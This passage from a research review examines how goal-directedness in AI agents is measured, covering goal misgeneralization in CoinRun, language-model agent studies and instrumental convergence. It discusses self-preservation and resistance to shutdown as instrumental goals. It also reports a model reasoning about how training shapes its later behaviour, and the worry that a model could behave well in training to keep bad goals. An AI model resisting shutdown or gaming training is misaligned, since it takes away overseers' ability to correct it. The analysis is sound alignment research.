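MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a measure of how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's choices. They first work out how mice of every level of competence would behave if they cared about the cheese but were otherwise as random as possible. If the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1, such a mouse goes towards the cheese with probability

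q = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

where β is 0 for a mouse that chooses at random and rises as the mouse becomes more reliable. They then choose the β that best predicts the real mouse. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the real mouse's choices, minus the same average for random guessing. If the real mouse goes towards the cheese with probability p, the best model has q = p, and the score is

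ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is ln 2 minus the entropy of the choice, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is. For a mouse that gets the cheese 90% of the time, the best β is ln 3 and the score is

0.693 − 0.095 − 0.230 = 0.37 nats

A nat is a unit of information, like a bit but based on natural logarithms. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 nats, and one that gets it half the time scores 0. In MacDermott and colleagues' own example, the mouse succeeds 80% of the time and scores 0.19.

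They interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the mouse is pursuing the goal rather than moving at random. Ten choices by the 90% mouse give 3.7 nats on average, or odds of about 40 to 1. The bacteria whose persistence Lee and McShea measured score only about 0.001 nats a move by the same formula, because they moved up the gradient only slightly more often than down it.

The mouse that always turns left scores 0 for the cheese, as it should. But it would score 0.69 if the utility function could depend on which way it turned, so the score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. Oddly, a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, though MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give it a negative score instead.

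### Different mechanisms with the same score

Suppose one robot mouse turns towards whichever side smells more strongly of cheese, and another uses a map to predict where each path leads. If both reach the cheese 90% of the time, both score 0.37, although the first works by feedback and the second plans. A rat that presses a lever out of habit can also score as high as one that presses it because it expects food, until an experimenter devalues the food.

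The measure doesn't always distinguish a goal from a subgoal either. Suppose a mouse's choices affect whether it gets the cheese only by affecting whether it goes through a certain door. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse must score at least as high for going through the door as for getting the cheese. This is useful for detecting goals early, since evidence of what an agent aims for tomorrow can reveal its aim for next week. But the scores don't show which of the two the mouse wants for its own sake.

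In a test on a small simulated grid, the researchers' program had to reach a goal area while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area, the best policy's score for reaching it fell, because more policies could do well by luck. The score stayed high when they instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy. Because the policy always headed for the nearest squares of the goal area, as if only those were its goal, the function that best predicted it was narrower than the one they had optimised it for.

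### Agents and devices

MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with random guessing, but a twitching robot is not random, and the rival explanation for its behaviour is a mechanical rule. Orseau and colleagues compare goals with rules directly. They moved a triangle around a small grid of walls and corridors containing four coloured balloons. An "agent" wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a shortest path. A "device" chooses each step according to its last step and what is directly in front of it. If G is the probability that the agent descriptions together give to the observed path, and D is the probability that the device descriptions give to it, then

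probability that the triangle is an agent = G / (G + D)

assuming that both kinds of description are equally likely at the start.

| Path | Better description |
|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device, by more than 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
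| Random steps, 100 in all | Device, by about 12 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then to a different one | Agent if goals can change on the way, device if they can't |

The roundabout path is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, probably because it is longer and the blue balloon is hard to reach by following a simple rule. The last path shows how much the conclusion depends on which devices the observer considers as alternatives to an agent with a goal. A device that could smell the balloons might also go straight to one of them, but Orseau and colleagues' devices can sense only what is directly in front of them.

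McGregor and colleagues' theorem challenges this method because it implies that optimal behaviour has no special feature by which to recognise an agent. Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiment by allowing only four goals. With unlimited goals, they would have to assume that simpler goals are more probable. McGregor and colleagues admit that they can't tell from their framework which of the permitted goals is the better description, and they suspect that the answer has to do with the limits on a system's memory and reasoning.

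### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Abel and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable. They adopt a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer must make a separate decision to judge whether a system meets each condition. Together, these four decisions make up a *reference frame*.

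The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can depend on what the agent is doing. In an example borrowed from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick, which could be part of the agent or part of its surroundings. Whether something is the source of its actions can depend on which variables an observer includes in a causal model. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20°C could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals. A fixed rule that gives different responses to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

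Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. The speed of a car also depends on a frame of reference, but in any given frame there is a right answer, and physicists can convert it to another frame. Nobody has yet worked out such conversions for agency. Still, some frames lead to better predictions than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's idea could become a principle for choosing between them. Under that principle, we would explain a rock's behaviour by the laws of motion rather than by its supposed goal of convincing us that it is a rock, because the laws predict its behaviour better.

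### Narrow goals, missing cheese and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, anything yellow or just to stop being hungry. Experimenters can separate some of these descriptions, for instance by offering yellow wax or feeding the mouse first. But however many tests they run, some more specific descriptions will still fit the results. A defender of Dennett could accept this and say that if two descriptions make the same predictions in every situation, there is no further fact about which goal the mouse has.

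Their next objection concerns goals that are out of reach. If there is no cheese in the maze, searching for it looks the same as wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their definition always gives a score of 0 for a goal that something can't influence. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this, although they first say that the definition would count anything as directed towards such a goal. The difficulty is that a mouse looking hard for the missing cheese also scores 0, as would a salmon heading for a stream that has dried up. MacDermott and colleagues had already written that a low score means a lack of evidence for a goal, which is not the same as a lack of a goal. One could also test the mouse in a maze that does contain cheese.

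The third problem arises when there are several agents. Suppose two mice compete for a piece of cheese, and one walks away. It may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To tell which, an observer has to consider what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The observer can treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment only while the second doesn't change its behaviour in response to the first. This is a serious difficulty in practice, but it doesn't show that the mice have no goals.

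Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking for goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This shows that networks that learn the same task can have very different weights, but it doesn't count against the Sokoban probes, which read activations. MacDermott and colleagues expect that understanding a network's inner workings could help to identify which outcomes it is pursuing, though in 2024 they thought such methods were still at an early stage.

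Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing agents in realistic simulations instead of trying to detect their goals. They accept that the existing measures can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

### Predictions in a new setting

Knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in new circumstances. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI system has a world model, correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training and always picks the option it expects to be best. They ask what an observer who has seen all its training behaviour can infer about its choices outside training.

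In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In training, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI chooses B. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two world models fit the training data equally well but make different predictions about these patients.

| World model | Success of A with the second drug | Success of B with the second drug |
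|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose B, and one with the second would choose A. The observer can't tell which model the AI has, because nobody altered a patient's blood pressure independently of everything else during training.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after a change of this kind. Ruling one out is easier if the new condition was already common in training. If the AI knows that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. Observers also can't determine from behaviour alone whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well if they had belonged to another group.

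These limits apply even when the observer knows the AI's goal. The uncertainty increases if the AI might have learned a different goal from the one its designers measured. If the AI has the intended goal, it might expect B's success rate to be up to 40 percentage points below A's. If the observer knows only that at least 90% of the outcomes the designers count as successes also count as successes for the AI, the gap could be up to 64 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, the gap could be up to 100 points, and the training behaviour doesn't help predict the choice.

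Bellot and colleagues show that observers can narrow the range by watching the AI in several environments instead of one, or by knowing something about which variables affect which. In the medical example, observers could simulate some patients who take the second drug and see which treatment the AI chooses, but they might then face the same problem with a third drug.

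## Which sense of goal fits language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes a command, such as opening a file or searching the web. The program carries out the command, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. Users give the agent a goal in words, such as "fix this bug", but that doesn't settle in which sense the agent has that goal.

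Definitions of AI agents disagree about whose goals an agent pursues. In 1997, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser required an agent to act "in pursuit of its own agenda". In 1999, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge described agents as acting "in order to meet their design objectives", in one of the seven definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare.

### Doing well at something and aiming at it

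In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that a system's design objective and its own goals can differ. Evolution gave insects instincts that let them maintain complex societies without understanding what those instincts achieve. Similarly, a program could become very good at trading shares, and gain power by doing so, without knowing that its trades affect society.

Ngo did not think that behaviour alone could show what a system's own goals are. Almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, so calling a system a utility maximiser doesn't identify its goals. An observer can use Dennett's intentional stance to make predictions, but only if they already know which goals are likely. We know this for chess programs, but for a huge neural network it is what we want to find out. Both approaches also have trouble with a system that often fails at what it is trying to do. MacDermott and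 colleagues' later measure allows for random mistakes, but not for systematic ones, such as those of a mouse that always searches where the cheese used to be.

Ngo therefore looked at how a system thinks. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had proposed that an optimiser is a system that searches through options for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Ngo found this promising, but asked what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents. He instead suggested six abilities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree.

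| Ability | What it involves | What a lack of it could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | A model of physics or language that leaves itself out |
| Planning | Considering many sequences of actions, including long ones | A question-answerer that only considers ways to split up a question |
| Consequentialism | Choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who follows a rule whatever comes of it |
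| Scale | Taking account of distant and long-term effects | An agent that cares only about small, local events |
| Coherence | Working as a whole towards the plan it judges best | A person whose impulses conflict with their considered aims |
| Flexibility | Changing plans as circumstances change | An agent that carries out its first plan regardless |

A chess program that uses search has a good deal of planning and consequentialism, but it has no self-awareness and evaluates only effects on the board. Ngo thought a navigation app that reroutes drivers around traffic was consequentialist to a limited extent, and that a calculator probably had none of the six properties.

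Ngo also argued that greater intelligence would not by itself give models these abilities, because training has to select for them. A model might answer questions that no human can answer and still lack these abilities. But he expected commercial pressure to favour agents that could work out for themselves how to achieve an assigned goal, and developers now train models to do this.

### When the learned goal is not the intended one

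In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to show experimentally that an agent can keep its skills in a new setting while pursuing the wrong goal. They used small neural networks that learned video games by trial and error. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the team moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

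Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make their agent go for coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards there.

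Training sometimes leaves the right goal unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, although its rewards had not favoured colour over shape.

These experiments show that a high training score doesn't determine what a system will pursue elsewhere, but not that the CoinRun agent represents the end of the level as a place to reach. It may have learned only to keep moving right and to jump when something is in the way, so "reach the right-hand end" is an attributed goal. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition requires that a goal predict the agent's behaviour better than a mechanical rule, in the sense of Orseau and colleagues' "agents and devices", but they calculated the probabilities for this comparison only in a simpler grid world.

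Even the design objective is harder to identify in a language model. Developers train the model to predict text, and then to be helpful, honest and harmless and to solve problems with checkable answers. The user adds another goal in the prompt. A model that does a task badly may be pursuing one of these objectives at the expense of another.

### Abilities that a model has but does not use

An agent can also fail at a task because it isn't able to do it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate what a model can do from how fully it uses its abilities for a given goal. Their measure is

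goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure each block any number of times, but a single reading of an 8-centimetre block was typically off by about 0.8 centimetres. Averaging 16 readings would reduce the error to about 0.2 centimetres.

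To measure a model's capability, the team had it estimate the height of one block in a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated which blocks it would choose if it made errors of that size in the main task.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Two blocks picked at random total 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest total 17.5. One model measures well enough to average 17.4, but its towers average only 16.8. It gains 1.8 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 2.4, so it scores 0.75. Another model measures badly and could average 16.8 at most, which it does, so it scores 1. Their towers are equally tall on average, but the first model scores lower because it doesn't make full use of its ability to measure.

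Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the extra text in the larger task did not explain the difference. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved the towers it built, but they still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

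The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so the score seems to reflect something fairly stable about each model. In one task, the environment had a 20% chance of replacing an action with a random one, which the model then had to correct. No model did this task perfectly, but the two leading models still scored very high because they built as well as their separate test predicted. They were evidently using feedback, since each had to read what had happened to the blocks before it could correct the error.

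Everitt and colleagues checked the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, so a low score probably doesn't mean that a model lacked the right method. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then went ahead without them. A better explanation may be that developers had also trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A low score for the goal in the prompt could then reflect the pursuit of another goal, much as an animal weighs food against the effort of getting it.

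The scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the environment's responses, so they were hard to test.

### A language model looking for its way through a grid

Everitt and colleagues measured only behaviour, but Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also examined the model's internal representations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, which had to reach a goal square in a grid of walls and open squares. Before each step, the model received the whole grid as text, reasoned about it in words, and chose to move up, down, left or right.

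The researchers compared its moves with those on the shortest paths. On grids with no inner walls, every move was on a shortest path, but in mazes with only one route between any two points, 67% were. The model also did worse on larger grids. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as "go down and to the right", which would have failed as the CoinRun agent's behaviour did.

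To test how the model handled subgoals, the team added a key to some grids. The prompt explained what keys and doors did.

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that collected the key |
|---|---|---|
| The key opens a door that blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without the key | 75.5% | – |

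When the agent needed the key, it always fetched it and opened the door, with hardly a wasted step. Removing the door makes the key useless, much as devaluation makes a rat's food worthless. In 83% of runs without the door, the agent left the key alone, so it was mostly treating the key as a means. In the other 17%, it collected the useless key. Three-quarters of its wasted moves in these grids went towards the key, compared with about half expected by chance. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, perhaps from descriptions of games, and that the goal in the prompt did not always override this association.

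Next the team looked for a world model. They trained probes to predict, from the model's activations just before it began to reason, whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The best probes were right about 70% of the time. Their predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest grids, but they were less accurate for walls. Accuracy on the whole grid fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

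If the probes recover what the model believes about the grid, some of its bad moves might be good according to those beliefs. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many mistakes come from an inaccurate map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. However, about half of all moves in an open grid bring the agent closer to any given square, so chance could account for much of that figure. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, which suggests the model uses information the probes miss.

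Other probes were trained to predict the model's next ten moves at once. Using activations from after the model's reasoning, the best probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 42% using activations from before the reasoning and 25% for random guessing. With the earlier activations, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. But paths through a grid often run straight for several squares, so guessing that the agent will keep going the same way would also do much better than chance.

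The causal evidence is the weakest. When the team replaced activations at a single layer with those from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere, the model's choices did not change. They changed only when the team replaced activations at all layers together, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. The Sokoban agent took a different route when Bush and colleagues edited its plan, but nobody has yet done this with the plans decoded from GPT-OSS-20B. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention tests to distinguish systems that store information about a goal from those that only appear to have one.

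A language-model agent also writes out its reasoning, which gives it a kind of plan that no rat or chess network has. In Everitt and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote, "I need to figure out the heights of the blocks first." This is an explicit subgoal that can be read like an item on STRIPS's list. But STRIPS always works on the items it stores, whereas Gemini wrote that it should measure the blocks again and then did not. To find out whether a written subgoal guides an agent, researchers would have to edit the text and see whether the agent's later steps changed to match.

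### Long tasks and "wanting"

The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete by how long human testers take to do them. Its original results showed this length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that would take people far longer, and found that some of the models' abilities are still growing exponentially.

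Models do worse when success is hard to define. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2023 that success at long tasks and "wanting" are nearly the same thing. Many people had remarked that language models turned out not to want much. Soares replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, and that we should expect the two to change together. The world is large and full of surprises, so any long plan will run into obstacles. To finish, an agent must keep returning to its target after each obstacle, and this is all that Soares means by wanting. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might start to say that one did if it threw out the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself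 back in.

Wanting in this sense is an attributed goal, close to what Nagel called persistence. Soares makes no claim about what happens inside the agent, so the argument doesn't depend on finding a represented goal there. On this reading, METR's results are evidence that language-model agents now want things much more than earlier ones did, at least while working on a task.

Everitt and colleagues' results count against treating ability and persistence as the same thing. GPT-4o carried out building instructions almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than other models when building was part of a larger task, so its persistence did not match its ability. Soares could answer that this happens only in easy tasks, because an agent that uses half its abilities will fail at a task that needs all of them. That seems right for the hardest tasks, but a very able agent might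 still complete moderately long ones without using all its abilities.

An agent might also persist in one kind of work but not in another. Arghal and colleagues hid most of the grid, so that the model saw only what was within three squares of places it had visited. It then backtracked needlessly, bumped into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked and returned to known dead ends. Both models' reasoning focused on the next step and rarely mentioned earlier ones. A general ability to overcome obstacles should have helped in such a simple maze. Perhaps newer models have this ability, but the results suggest that an agent can learn to overcome the obstacles common in programming without learning to overcome obstacles in general.

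An agent that works on a bug for a day and then on an unrelated spreadsheet has returned persistently to two different targets, both of which came from its users. This doesn't show that it has a target of its own that lasts from one task to the next. When several agents and people divide a long task, the persistence may belong to the group as a whole. Ngo similarly argued that a group can pursue a goal even if none of its members is much of an agent.

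Soares also claims, with less argument, that the target an agent returns to need not be the one its developers trained it for. Early humans behaved as if they wanted to leave as many descendants as possible, until they invented contraception. CoinRun supports the possibility of such a mismatch, though its agent was far simpler than a language model. Soares thinks that if an agent did have a lasting target its developers hadn't intended, their attempts to shut it down would be just another obstacle.

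### Instrumental convergence

The worry about shutdown is an instance of instrumental convergence. In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) traces the argument to Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Omohundro argued in 2008 that goal-directed systems would tend to have "drives" such as self-protection. In 2012 Bostrom described self-preservation as useful to advanced agents almost whatever their final goals. Other common examples of such instrumental goals are acquiring resources, improving oneself and preventing changes to one's goals.

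The argument is partly about keeping options open. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can bring about only one of them if it lets itself be switched off, but any of the other nine if it stays on. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent most wants, staying on is better for nine goals out of ten. However, developers don't choose an agent's goals at random. An agent whose main goal was to stop when asked would prefer to be switched off. Ngo points out that even a highly capable agent might never seek power if its goal were to remain subordinate to people.

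Most senses of "goal" are too weak for this argument. A thermostat can't keep a room warm if someone unplugs it, but it does nothing to prevent this because it responds only to temperature. A design objective isn't enough either, since an agent can do well at something without knowing what its success depends on. The agent must represent the outcome and be able to plan. It also needs a world model that includes itself and the people who could stop it, which a chess program lacks. Ngo emphasises that the goal must also be large enough for power or resources to help. An agent that only has to cross a grid would gain nothing by acquiring more computers.

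But an agent could learn to seek resources without reasoning about them. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was always useful. When the team reversed the numbers, the agents still tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless and fetching them took time. They had learned to pursue a subgoal for its own sake. An agent that learned to gather money or computing power in this way could be dangerous even if it never planned to use them. According to Ngo, AI systems could gain power by seeking it as a means to other goals, by seeking it as a final goal, or by receiving it from people without having sought it.

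There is some evidence that a language model can reason about changes to its own behaviour. Højmark and Newman (2026) read transcripts of ordinary tests at Apollo Research and report, in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally considered that developers might train later models on its output. It sometimes reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training could reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had asked it to, and the tests did not mention training.

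In Ngo's terms, this is a sign of self-awareness and of some concern for long-term effects. The model's reasoning takes into account that its present choice may change its future behavior, a fact no chess program could represent. This reasoning also resembles goal preservation, one of the standard instrumental subgoals. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and keep those goals.

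The finding doesn't show that GLM-5.3 has a stable goal to protect. The model reasoned this way only occasionally, and the goals it seemed to be protecting were ones it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman suspect the reasoning grew out of elaborate attempts during training to work out what would earn a reward. If so, the model may have learned to think about training because doing so earned reward, before it had any goal to preserve. To show that the model had a lasting goal, researchers would have to find it making different choices in many situations to bring about the same later outcome.

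### Whose ends are they?

Some philosophers would say all this evidence is irrelevant, because an AI system's ends come from the people who make and use it. Fourie develops this view from Aristotle. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because a carpenter made it and people use it that way. The wood has no tendency to become a bed. An AI system is a far more complicated artefact, but in Fourie's view its ends are just as external, since they come from training, deployment and the institutions around it.

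Fourie argues that a system whose ends all come from people can still develop troublesome subgoals of its own. The argument uses Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity*, which is what must be the case if a given end is to come about. Building a house requires bricks and beams, no matter who wanted the house. Similarly, if developers reward an agent for carrying out long plans and then deploy it where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary for its task, even if nobody specified this. Developers, companies and users may also impose different ends on the same system, and these can combine in ways that none of them intended. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals, for example by shortening the period over which an agent plans, rather than expect to eliminate them like software bugs.

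This is a good reply to anyone who is reassured that an agent's ends come from someone else. If a company's agent takes over its servers, it doesn't matter to the company that the goal came from a user's prompt. But hypothetical necessity explains less than Fourie suggests, because an end can require certain means without the system pursuing them. A house needs bricks, but a half-built house doesn't fetch them. To pursue the means, a system must either represent the end and work out what it requires, or have learned in training to do what it requires. Experiments such as the one with the key and the door can test whether a particular agent does either.

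Theories of self-maintenance give a different reason for thinking that an AI system's goals are not its own. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that a user sets the standard for a thermostat, while a cell's standards come from what it needs to stay alive. On this account, a language-model agent has no goal of its own, because it doesn't make or repair the chips it runs on, and its stored parameters stay the same whether or not it finishes its task.

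López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish goal-directedness from agency. In their theory, an organism is goal-directed if it tends to keep itself viable, and it becomes an agent when it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. *E. coli* maintains itself but cannot predict what a different action would lead to. A language-model agent can describe in detail what its actions will lead to, but its own upkeep does not depend on whether it is right.

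They don't think the difference between internal and external ends separates every organism from every possible machine. An agent that earned money and used it to rent the computers it ran on would be harder to separate from an organism. If it stopped earning, it would stop running, so its continued existence would depend on its success, unlike that of today's agents. It would still depend on people to make the computers, but a tapeworm also depends on its host for almost everything.
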